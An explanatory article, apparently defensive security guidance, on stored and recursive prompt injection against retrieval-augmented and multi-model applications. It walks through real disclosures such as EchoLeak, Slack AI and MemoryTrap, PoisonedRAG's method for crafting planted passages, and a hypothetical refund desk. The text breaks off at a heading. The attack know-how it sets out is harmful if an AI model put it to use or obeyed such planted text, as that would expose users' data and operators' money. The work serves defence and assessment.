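# Stored and recursive prompt injection: poisoned retrieval databases and model outputs that hijack other models

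## How stored text and model output become instructions

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights or to the server behind it. A line in an e-mail, a web page or a customer's message can be enough if the application copies it into the model's input. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) credits the name to the software developer Simon Willison, who coined it in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

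In the first prompt injections, people typed text into a chatbot to make it ignore its operator's rules. Applications have since added document stores, memories and chains of model calls, which allow two more kinds of injection. A stored injection sits in a database, document or memory until the application passes it to a model, often in the session of a user who has had no contact with the attacker. A recursive injection makes one model produce output that instructs a second model. Both work because a prompt has no enforced boundary between the operator's instructions and other text.

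### One sequence of tokens

An application converts all the text for a language model into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From that sequence x₁ … xₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁ … xₙ). The application picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The sequence might contain a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a user's question and four passages from a database. Tokens from the passages enter the same calculation as tokens from the system prompt and differ only by their content and position. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that under the hood there is "only ever 'next token'".

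Model vendors use special tokens, called role tags, to mark where text from the system prompt, the user, the model's own reasoning or a tool begins and ends. They also train their models to give the system prompt priority over the user and to treat tool output as information, not instructions. But this ranking is learned in training, and no parser enforces it when the model runs.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how role tags affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a small classifier to tell from the activations which tag surrounded a token. Since the words were the same in every copy, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening placed entirely inside user tags. The classifier still gave passages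 in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text, so in this test style affected the activations more than the tag did.

Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded in the group with the lowest confusion and 70% in the group with the highest. This is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of style directly. When they rephrased one type of attack text to keep its argument but remove the imitated style, success fell from 61% to 10%. The classifier needs a model's activations, which outsiders can get only for models with open weights, so conclusions about what happens inside closed commercial models remain extrapolations. A passage in a database that feeds a model can probably acquire some of a user's authority if it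 is worded like a user's request, whatever tag surrounds it.

A prompt injection works as long as the model parses it, even if no human can read it, according to *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks. The standard example, which appears in OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, is a CV with white text on a white background. The recruiter can't see this text, but the software that extracts the CV's contents drops the colour and keeps the words, so a model that later answers questions about the candidate receives them.

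### From a question to a prompt

Much of the outside text in prompts gets there through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application searches a collection of texts, the retrieval store, and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. Operators like it because they can change what the application knows by editing documents, without retraining the model. A typical query goes through these steps:

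1. In advance, the application splits every document into passages, often a few hundred tokens long, because whole documents would crowd the prompt.
2. An embedding model turns each passage d into a vector e(d), a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The application saves passages and vectors in the retrieval store.
3. When a user asks a question q, the same embedding model computes e(q), and the store scores the passages against it. A common score is the cosine similarity, s(q, d) = e(q) · e(d) / (‖e(q)‖ ‖e(d)‖), which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls towards 0 as the texts have less to do with each other.
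4. The store returns the k passages with the highest scores, where k is a small number that the developer sets.
5. The application assembles the prompt from the system prompt, the question and the k passages, usually with a heading such as "citations" in front of the passages.
6. The model reads the result as one sequence and answers.

A single database entry can be enough to attack this pipeline. NVIDIA's developer post *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* describes an application that answers questions about people's favourite books. Its database has a line for each person, including one recording that Sonia Young liked *Sherlock Holmes*. When a user asks about Sonia's taste, the application retrieves that line and answers correctly. An attacker then submits a malicious entry through the web form that collects people's preferences. Part of the entry resembles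 users' questions, which earns it a high score in step 3. The entry also contains an instruction to disregard the other evidence as out of date and a false statement that everybody's favourite book is *The Divine Comedy*. The next search for Sonia's preferences returns both the attacker's entry and the true one, and the application answers *The Divine Comedy*.

NVIDIA offers this as an illustration and reports no trial of how often it works. The example assumes that the search retrieves the planted text and that the model follows it, two conditions any such attack must meet. It still shows how a store differs from a chat window. Every component worked as designed. The form accepted free text, and the search returned the entries closest in meaning, using a similarity score that doesn't account for who wrote a passage. The attacker was gone by the time the entry took effect, which could have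 been months later and in every session where a user asked about books.

### Direct, indirect, stored and recursive injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the application. The damage mostly stays in the attacker's own session, although NVIDIA notes in a later post that the attacker can use it to probe how the application behaves.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the user is the victim. The attacker puts text where an application will pick it up, and a user's request brings it into the prompt. They demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools, and described four delivery methods. In passive delivery, the text sits on a web page or in a code repository until a search finds it. In active delivery, the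 attacker sends it, for instance in an email that an assistant will process. In user-driven delivery, the attacker tricks people into pasting the text themselves. In hidden delivery, a small first injection makes the model fetch a larger one, or the text is hidden in an image or an encoding.

Stored injection is a form of indirect injection in which a database, document or memory keeps the injected text and supplies it repeatedly. For example, an indirect injection in an e-mail becomes a stored one if the assistant saves the e-mail in a searchable archive instead of reading it once and discarding it. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues noted that an injection could persist across sessions by copying itself into a model's memory. Brodt and colleagues divide attacks on language models into stages like those of malware, and they place poisoned memories and retrieval stores in the persistence stage.

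In recursive injection, the malicious instruction comes from a model's output. Some developers have a second model check the first model's output for harmful content. An attacker can get past this check with injected text that makes the first model include an instruction for the checker in its output, as Schulhoff explains in *Recursive Injection*, a page of the online guide Learn Prompting that credits 2023 work by Kang and colleagues. Schulhoff adds that such attacks are difficult because the attacker has to anticipate how the developer has set up the second model. His example is a checker that answers yes or no, but many applications now pass one model's text to another that can do far more, and the second model may be a later call to the first. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes agents, which are programs that let a model choose and carry out actions, as systems that process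 a model's output and feed the results back to it as context.

All of these plant a command, but an attacker can also plant false information, which is called knowledge poisoning. In NVIDIA's medical example, someone adds snippets to a drug database that invent side effects or recommend dangerous doses, and the model faithfully summarises them when asked about the drug. The *RAG Poisoning* entry in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers both misleading information and injections with malicious instructions.

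The distinction between commands and false statements determines which defences can help. A filter may be able to detect a command because commands are out of place in a store of facts, and a model that kept commands and data perfectly apart would ignore it. That model would still repeat the false dose, because it is meant to use retrieved text as information. In an application with tools, commands can do more because they can trigger actions unrelated to the user's question, but a false statement can also lead to a harmful action if a model applies a correct rule to it. In practice the two overlap. The attacker's entry in the book example contains a command to disregard other evidence and a false claim about what people like to read, and its remark that the other records are out of date acts partly as a claim and partly as a command.

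### Why there is no parameterised query for prompts

NIST traces many vulnerabilities of language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel, and compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection. The comparison is sound, and since software developers know how to prevent SQL injection, it gives some reason to hope that prompt injection can be prevented too.

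SQL injection exploits an application that builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into a string. If the input contains SQL syntax, the database engine parses it as part of the command. In a parameterised query, the programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the input. The engine parses the command without the input and then uses the input only as a value, so nothing in it can become syntax.

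Stored cross-site scripting unfolds more like stored prompt injection. An attacker posts a comment that contains a script, the website saves it, and the browser of every later visitor runs the script with that visitor's access to the site. As with the book entry, the attacker writes once and the harm occurs in other people's sessions. Brodt and colleagues, who compared prompt injection with SQL, script and operating-system command injection, also find that it shares more with script injection than with SQL injection, because prompt and script injection both take over the application's execution context and can spread well beyond a database. They add that the three older injections are deterministic, whereas a model may follow a planted instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. Passing a single test is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

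Cross-site scripting also has a mechanical remedy. The website encodes the few characters that have a special meaning in HTML, so the browser shows the script as harmless text. SQL and HTML both have a formal grammar, which lets the defender fix in advance what counts as an instruction. David C argues that language models have no equivalent. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to prefer the operator's instructions, or mark passages as data, but he regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not contain it. He considers lists of forbidden phrases the weakest defense, since an attacker can reword a command endlessly. He concludes that prompt injection may never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection can be.

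A model can't summarise a document unless the document's words influence its output, and a planted command influences the output through the same computation. Blocking that influence altogether would also prevent the summary. A database can avoid this problem because it can compare a visitor's input with a column of names without executing any of it.

NVIDIA was more optimistic and advised developers to prevent stored injection by "appropriately sanitizing user input". This can help in the book application, where a favourite book is a short string and the form can limit its length and reject anything that does not parse as a title. Sanitizing works best on narrow formats, so it helps much less with complaints, e-mails and wiki pages, which need to be free text. For less structured collections, NVIDIA itself advises only thinking carefully about sources and risk.

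David C says developers should think of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party manipulates into acting on its behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls the language model "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what it can do. The closest equivalent to a parameterised query may lie outside the model, in systems that set the plan of action before any model reads untrusted text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the latest OWASP guidance similarly tells developers to assume the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail and to design the surrounding system accordingly.

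### What the standards bodies call these attacks

NIST calls an attack a "direct prompting attack" when the attacker queries the model and "indirect prompt injection" when the attacker modifies outside sources that the application will read. OWASP ranks prompt injection first in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, last revised in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists data and model poisoning fifth in the revised order and vector and embedding weaknesses, the category for RAG pipelines and vector databases, ninth. OWASP's separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), includes Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07). Of these three, ASI07 is the closest to recursive injection.

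MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, divides these attacks more finely in ATLAS. *LLM Prompt Injection* (AML.T0051) has direct, indirect and triggered forms. The triggered form includes text already in the victim's environment that takes effect when a user's action or another event sets it off. *RAG Poisoning* (AML.T0070) is a separate technique, as is *False RAG Entry Injection* (AML.T0071), which covers content inside one stored entry that the model takes for a separate retrieved document. MITRE warns that this can bypass data monitoring and that nobody can delete the false document directly, because the store has no record of it as a document. A stored injection can fall under several of these headings, so an assessor who looks up only one may miss relevant controls.

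Prompt injection's first place on OWASP's list reflects the judgement of practitioners. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it would not make the top ten if OWASP counted only recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because teams fight it hard, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but the count could also be low because attackers have so far found easier ways in.

### A support desk with three models

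A hypothetical support desk at a small company has all the parts these attacks need. Customers submit tickets through a web form, and the desk keeps them in the same retrieval store as its help articles because old tickets often contain the answers to new ones. Three language models handle the tickets.

| Model | What it reads | What it writes | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A new ticket | A summary for model B | Nothing beyond writing |
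| B | The summary and the top k passages from the store | A reply to the customer | Issue refunds |
| C | The reply that B has drafted | A verdict: send or hold | Release or stop the reply |

C checks every reply before it leaves the desk, but it doesn't check refunds, which go through as soon as B orders them. The store also holds both help articles written by staff and tickets that anyone with a browser can write, and the search in step 3 scores both on the same scale.

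A customer might hide an instruction in a ticket. If A treats it as an instruction while summarising the ticket, that is an ordinary injection. If B then treats part of A's summary as an instruction, the injection is recursive. If the ticket stays in the store and B fetches it weeks later to answer someone else, the injection is stored, and it reaches B, the model that can spend money, without passing through A. B's reply could in turn carry an instruction for C.

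Another customer's ticket contains no instructions, but it includes a claim, written like a staff note, that the company now refunds any order within a year of purchase. The limit in the help article is thirty days. B retrieves both passages, and if it relies on the newer one, it will pay the refund while following its own rules exactly. C will not stop the reply, because it is polite and consistent.

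## Find everyone who can write to the store

Anyone with a browser can write to the support desk's store through its ticket form. Most stores have several other ways in, and the people responsible for an application often know only some of them, because a connector that a colleague switched on last year keeps adding text unnoticed.

The most reliable way to find the other routes is to work backwards from the store. The team first lists everything that adds entries to it: manual uploads, scheduled synchronisation, connectors to other products, and any code through which the application saves text itself. For each of these, the team identifies the source and everyone who can create or edit text there. Some of that text will come from somewhere else, as when a wiki page quotes a customer's e-mail, so the team should keep tracing it until they reach the person who wrote the words. To check the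 list, they can draw fifty entries at random and try to name the author of each. If nobody can name the author of an entry, the list probably lacks a route.

An assessment should record, for each route into the store, who can use it, whether a person reviews the text before it becomes searchable, and whose sessions will later read it. Assessors tend to neglect the readers, but planted text does harm mainly when its reader has rights that its writer lacks, for example when a stranger writes it and an employee with access to salary data asks a question that retrieves it. The reader can also be the attacker. A customer who plants a false refund rule can file a second ticket and collect the money, because the model that reads the rule can issue refunds.

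The table gives the usual answers, which an assessor should replace with the facts of the application.

| Route | Who can write | Review before indexing | Whose sessions read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public forms and tickets | Anyone | Usually none | Any user whose question resembles the text |
| E-mail | Anyone who knows an address | Spam and malware filters | The recipient, or a whole team if it shares the mailbox |
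| Shared documents and chat | Colleagues and invited guests | Usually none | Everyone with search access, including people who never open the document |
| Scraped pages and wikis | Site owners, editors, people who post comments | None by the application's operator | All users |
| Logs | Anyone who can send a request to a server | None | Engineers and analysts, who often have wide access |
| Code repositories | Contributors, and authors of the packages that the code uses | Code review, which rarely extends to packages | Every developer who copies the project |
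| Connectors | Everyone who can write in the connected product | Whatever that product has | All users of the store |
| Insiders' direct edits | Staff and contractors with an account | Ordinary editing, if any | All users, who tend to trust the text |
| The agent's own notes | The agent, people whose text it reads, and any program that can edit its files | Usually none | The same user's later sessions, or everyone's if users share a memory |

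### Text from outside the organisation

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Microsoft's office software, answers questions only for an organisation's own staff, but strangers can write some of what it reads. It searches the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history, and anyone can send the user an e-mail (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Ravia's team at Aim Security used this to build an attack called EchoLeak. They sent one long e-mail that a retrieval system would split into many passages, each presented as guidance on a different staff matter. When an employee later asked Copilot about one of those matters, the search could return part of the e-mail alongside the employee's own documents. Instructions in that part made the model write an image address containing sensitive data, and the employee's browser sent the data out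 when it tried to load the image. The employee didn't have to open the e-mail or click on anything.

The attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study, classes the attack as remote and unauthenticated, so the attacker needs no account. Aim's researchers demonstrated the attack. They contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild.

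Logs are easier to overlook than mailboxes, because few people think of a log as something that strangers write. But a web server typically records the address of each request, including those it refuses, and the sender chooses the address. GrafanaGhost, which Noma Security disclosed in April 2026, was an attack on the AI assistant in Grafana, which companies use to monitor their systems and business data. According to CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, the attacker needs no login and begins by crafting a web address. Hidden instructions reach the assistant through Grafana's handling of logs. The assistant then tries to load an image from the attacker's server and attaches the victim's data to the request.

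Noma and Grafana disagree about how much the victim has to do. Noma says the attack runs without any user interaction. Joe McManus, Grafana's chief information security officer, disputed this in a statement in Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection*, saying a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had warned the user about them. They are disputing the obedience rate, the share of cases in which the model follows the planted instructions. McManus assumes that malicious instructions can be in the logs, so this route belongs on the list whoever is right. Grafana fixed the flaw and said that no data had leaked from its cloud service. Noma told eSecurity Planet, in *GrafanaGhost Flaw Allows Silent Data Exfiltration*, that it had not observed anyone using the attack.

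### Text from colleagues, connectors and code

Slack AI answers questions from the messages in a company's Slack workspace. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the security company PromptArmor in August 2024, describes a way to steal data through it. Slack AI searches all public channels, including those the user has never joined. In the demonstration, the attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. Another user had saved an API key in a private channel. When that user asked Slack AI for the key, the search put both messages into the prompt, and the model answered with a false error message and a link. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker, who never had access to the private channel. The answer cited the user's own message but not the attacker's.

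Slack at first found the evidence insufficient and replied that all members of a workspace are meant to be able to search its public channels. SC Media reports that Slack announced a patch one day after PromptArmor published. Slack described the problem more narrowly than PromptArmor did. Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* reports Slack's statement that someone with an account in the same workspace could, in very limited circumstances, phish users for certain data, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The search rule was intentional, as Slack said, and it was harmless while people read the results themselves and could ignore a strange message in a channel they had never heard of. Once a model read the results, any member who could open a public channel could write into a colleague's prompt.

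Slack's condition that the attacker needs an account may not hold for files. From 14 August 2024, Slack AI also drew on uploaded documents and files from connected services such as Google Drive. PromptArmor tested before that date, so it could only argue that the attack would probably work if an employee downloaded a hostile PDF and uploaded it to Slack. If it does, anyone whose document an employee uploads can write to the store. Connectors generally have the same effect, because anyone who can write in the connected product can also write to the store.

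Colleagues can also write to code repositories, the shared folders in which programmers keep a project. Check Point Research pointed out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its project settings in an ordinary file in the repository. Anyone with permission to change the repository can edit that file, and teammates inherit the settings when they copy the project.

### Text that an agent saves for itself

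Claude Code also keeps notes between sessions in memory files on the user's computer. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes MemoryTrap, an attack that Cisco researchers used to show how outsiders could write to these files. A user asks the agent to set up a repository, and the agent offers to install the packages it needs. The user agrees, and one of the packages runs a script during installation, which the package system allows. The script overwrites the agent's memory files for every project and changes a global setting so that the attacker's text enters the agent's context with each new prompt. In the version Cisco tested, the first 200 lines of a memory file went straight into the system prompt.

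In a proof of concept, the researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and the agent complied each time. Then they planted bad security advice. When they asked where to store an API key, the agent told them to put it in a source file that they would share with others, and gave no warning. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it treats the machine's user and any script running with that user's rights as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

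Anthropic has a point, since a hostile script with the user's rights could steal files without any help from a language model. But poisoning the memory can let the attacker's influence outlast the script, because the agent keeps giving bad advice in later sessions and other projects. In an interview in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, describes how one poisoned memory can also reach other users and subagents. The published demonstration shows one developer's agent giving bad advice, so the evidence for spread to other people is weaker than the evidence for persistence. The list of routes should include every program that can edit the memory files, as well as the agent itself.

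Companies already use another route into memory for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on some websites that open the visitor's assistant with a prompt supplied by the link. Besides asking for a summary, the prompt tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that tools for making them are freely available. Once an assistant has saved such an entry, it can affect later conversations on unrelated subjects, according to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*. Microsoft observed attempts, and how many assistants saved the entry can't be determined from the number of buttons. Each click also affects only the visitor's own assistant. But the companies were real businesses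 acting on the open web, whereas the other four cases were researchers' demonstrations.

### How often people plant instructions

Slack, Microsoft and Grafana each reported no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws in their products. This is only moderately reassuring, because victims would have noticed little. Slack AI didn't cite the attacker's message, and Ravia's team found that they could stop Copilot from citing the hostile e-mail too.

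Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) counted injections on the public web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched the pages for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups and partly one by one, and kept only text that functions as an instruction to an automated reader. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers. Of 31,206 matches, 15,387 remained, on 11,722 pages.

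Only the Common Crawl data can be used to estimate prevalence, because the researchers searched the other two services specifically for injections. It contained 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. A company that scraped 100,000 pages at random would therefore expect to collect about one page with an injection. But real scrapers don't choose pages at random, and the injections are clustered. In the combined data, 54 templates account for 95% of the instances, and one of the most common appeared 1,463 times on two hosts.

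Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in Common Crawl, and third parties whose content a platform hosts, such as people who post job advertisements, wrote another 18%. Commenters wrote only 2%, but comments were the source on 81 of the 285 affected hosts. When someone building a store scrapes a reputable site with an open comment section, the site's commenters can also write to the store.

Few of these injections were meant to steal anything. The largest group, 8,894 instances, was meant to disrupt automated readers, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Others were meant to forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material (4,093), expose bots (3,096) or promote a product, a source or a job candidate (1,521). Only 13 instances, on ten hosts, were meant to extract secrets or system prompts, and another 157 were meant to make the reader run commands. Both kinds mainly targeted customer-support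 agents. A company that scrapes the web is therefore most likely to pick up an injection from a site owner who only wants to keep scrapers away, and the injection will spoil the model's answer.

Many of these injections would never reach a retrieval store. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as headers and comments in the code, and a scraper that keeps only the body text discards them. Such a scraper does keep text that readers can't see because of its colour, and Khodayari and colleagues found 2,397 injections with too little contrast against the background. Models that did receive the text seldom followed the injected instructions, and the highest rate in the researchers' own trials was 8%, for smaller models.

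The count is still a minimum. A keyword search misses the texts a careful attacker would write, such as false statements or injections that read like ordinary requests, because they contain none of the search phrases. The finding that 99% of the instances try to override the model's task partly reflects the search terms, many of which were orders to ignore earlier instructions. A crawl of public pages also can't reach mailboxes or ticket queues, where an attacker can target a particular company and has more to gain.

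Job applications are one such private queue. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, a 2025 paper by Akdemir and Levy, reports on CVs submitted to the job site Indeed, where they work. They found real applicants who had added instructions telling a model to rate them as outstanding candidates. In every case they identified, the instructions were in very small white text, and the wording often followed phrases that circulate online as tips for beating the system. These examples don't establish how common the practice is, but they show that people with no technical background will plant instructions when a form accepts free text and something they want depends on the answer, conditions that a refund form also meets.

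Akdemir and Levy also ran 1,200 experiments, combining ten injection texts they wrote with five OpenAI models and 24 ways of writing and protecting the prompt. The reasoning model o4-mini resisted all ten texts without special protection, and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini resisted them with the right safeguards. An applicant who keeps rewriting the injection until it works would be a harder test than these ten fixed texts.

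### The support desk's routes, in order

The support desk's store contains help articles and old tickets, and their text comes from four sources. Staff write the articles, and customers write the messages in the tickets. The desk keeps old tickets because they contain answers, so the store must also hold model B's replies, and customers have some influence over those. The help articles probably also include passages that staff copied from outside companies, such as suppliers, couriers or payment companies.

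| Rank | Route | Who can write | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customers' words in old tickets | Anyone with a browser | None |
| 2 | B's replies, saved with the tickets | B, under the influence of whatever it has read | Model C, which only decides whether to send |
| 3 | Outside text copied into help articles | Suppliers and other firms | The member of staff who copies it |
| 4 | Staff's own edits to help articles | Support staff | Colleagues, if they look |

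The routes are in order of likelihood because all four lead to B, which can pay out money in any customer's session. Tickets come first because their author can be anonymous, can try as often as they like and doesn't have to get past a human reader. B's saved replies come second. A customer can ask a question that leads B to repeat a false claim, which is then stored worded as the company's own statement, and a later search may retrieve it as an earlier answer. Help articles come third because outsiders have fewer chances to get text into them and a member of staff has to read it first. Dishonest staff come last because they are few and easier to identify.

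Ranking the routes by damage alone would change their order. A false refund rule would be more convincing in a help article than in a ticket, and if it replaced the true one, B would retrieve nothing that contradicts it. It is therefore worth recording who changed what through the fourth route, even though the desk will probably never need the record.

### Index a source or leave it out

Leaving a source out of the store is the only measure that blocks every attack through that source. Filters that screen text on entry let some attacks through, and models differ in how well they resist them. However, the application can no longer answer from a source that is left out.

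Vendors sometimes offer this choice as a setting. Slack's settings let administrators stop Slack AI from reading files, and PromptArmor advised them to do so until Slack had resolved the problem. Ravia wrote that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak, the attack on Copilot, but Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a shorter page from the same company, states that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external e-mail. If that page is correct, the setting would have blocked the attack, though Copilot would have been much less useful to a salesperson whose work consists of e-mail from customers. Administrators should test what such a setting does before relying on it.

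Instead of excluding a source, an operator can keep it and give it less authority, as Anthropic did when it took memories out of the system prompt. Cisco considers this a significant reduction of the risk. This protects less than exclusion because the model still reads the text, and Ye and colleagues' experiments on role tags suggest that wording can matter more to a model than where the text appears. An operator can also index only part of a source, such as a website's articles without the comments, or limit who reads it.

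To decide whether to drop a source or add a review step, the operator needs to know how much the answers rely on it. An application can log for two weeks which passages reached the prompt and which of them the answers relied on. If strangers can write to a source and few useful answers rely on it, the operator loses little by dropping it. If many answers rely on it, a review step is worth the effort.

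For the support desk, this probably means removing raw tickets from the collection that B searches. Staff could still search them, and when a ticket contains a new solution, someone could write it up as a short help article. That takes staff time, and B's answers will be worse until the articles are written. The desk could instead let B search a customer's own old tickets in that customer's sessions. This would stop one customer's text from reaching another, but it would not stop a customer from planting a false refund rule in one ticket and claiming the money in the next.

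## Test whether a planted document is retrieved and followed

Text planted in a source that stays in the store does harm only if a search retrieves it and the model then acts on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and uses them to build a knowledge-poisoning attack that has become the standard comparison for later work. An assessor can measure each condition separately in a copy of the application. Together, the measurements show how exposed the application is, and comparing them helps the team decide whether to change the search or the model first.

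### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

The attacker picks a target question Q and a false answer R that they want the application to give. The store D scores each text T by its similarity to Q, s(Q, T), and returns E(Q; D), the k texts with the highest scores. A planted text P meets the retrieval condition if fewer than k other texts score higher. It meets the generation condition if the model answers R after reading P.

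An attacker with M target questions plants a set of texts, Γ, and wants to solve this problem:

max over Γ of (1/M) · Σᵢ 𝟙[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

The bracket equals 1 when the model, given question Qᵢ and the k texts retrieved from the poisoned store, gives the attacker's answer, and 0 when it doesn't. The whole expression is therefore the attack success rate. An outsider can't solve it directly, because they can't see the other texts in the store or the model's internals.

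Zou and colleagues got round this by building each planted text from two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ joins the two. I is a false passage of about thirty words, written by a language model. The attacker checks that a model reading only this passage gives the answer R, and asks for another version if it doesn't. This took fewer than three requests per passage on average. S makes the whole text resemble the question. An attacker who knows the embedding model can tune S with gradient methods, and one who doesn't can use the question itself as S, since no other text is closer to it.

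The attacker may need very little, as this example with invented scores shows. A customer asks the support desk whether they can return a coffee machine after six weeks, and k is 3.

| Passage | Score | Rank before the attack | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted ticket: a similar question, then a false one-year rule | 0.88 | not in the store | 1 |
| Help article: refunds within thirty days | 0.81 | 1 | 2 |
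| Old ticket: a kettle returned after two weeks | 0.74 | 2 | 3 |
| Help article: how to pack a return | 0.69 | 3 | 4 |
| Old ticket: a broken coffee machine | 0.66 | 4 | 5 |

The planted ticket only has to score higher than the k-th best of the other passages, which scores 0.69. Without the similar question at its start, it might score 0.71 and still come third. In a store with ten old tickets about returning coffee machines, the third-best score might be 0.80, and 0.71 would not be enough. If the customer had asked about a lost parcel, the planted ticket would probably have scored far too low to be retrieved.

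The correct help article is still in the prompt after the attack, so Model B could answer either thirty days or one year. The generation condition depends on which answer it gives.

### What the first measurements showed

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public question sets, each with its own store: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each set. They planted five texts per question, retrieved five texts per query, and tried eight models, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and several sizes of Llama 2 and Vicuna. They counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply. Before the attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

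The comparison on Natural Questions with PaLM 2 separates the two conditions. The researchers planted five texts and retrieved five, so the middle column gives both the share of planted texts that the search found and the share of the model's context that was planted.

| What the attacker planted | Planted share of the five retrieved texts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question, repeated | 100% | 3% |
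| Meaningless characters tuned to score highly | 99% | 1% |
| Text tuned to steer the model, unrelated to the search | 0% | 2% |
| A command that names the question and the answer | 73% | 62% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The meaningless characters come from corpus poisoning, a 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues. It fills the search results for many questions at once, but with texts that contain nothing for a model to repeat. Later authors use the term for planting any text in a retrieval store.

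Neither condition is enough by itself, since the first three attacks each fail one of them completely. The command did worse than the combined text, but the search also fetched it less often, so the gap doesn't show that models resist commands better than false statements. On HotpotQA, where the search found 99% of the planted commands, they succeeded 93% of the time. The false passage alone reached 100% there, so adding the question was unnecessary, possibly because HotpotQA's detailed questions share so many words with any passage about their subject that the passage ranks highly anyway.

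The 97% success rate was measured on models from 2023, in a set-up unusually favourable to the attacker. With five planted texts and five texts retrieved, the model often read only the attacker's texts. When Zou and colleagues varied the number of planted texts among the five, the attack succeeded for 48% of the Natural Questions targets with one, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. On HotpotQA, with five planted texts but fifty retrieved, success fell to 41%, which is still high when nine-tenths of the context is genuine.

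The attack also depends on guessing the question. Among 1,000 other questions, the search returned planted texts for only 0.3%, and the answers didn't change. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes PoisonedRAG among attacks on fixed, known questions. Of the 64 attack studies it counts, 31 instead pursue unknown future questions or explore the store adaptively, but only 2 of 56 defence studies address such attacks. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) redirects any question to a planted text, but the attacker must also be able to add words to the user's query, which requires a compromised plugin or server. Questions to a support desk are easier to guess, because customers will predictably ask how long they have to return something.

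### One planted document

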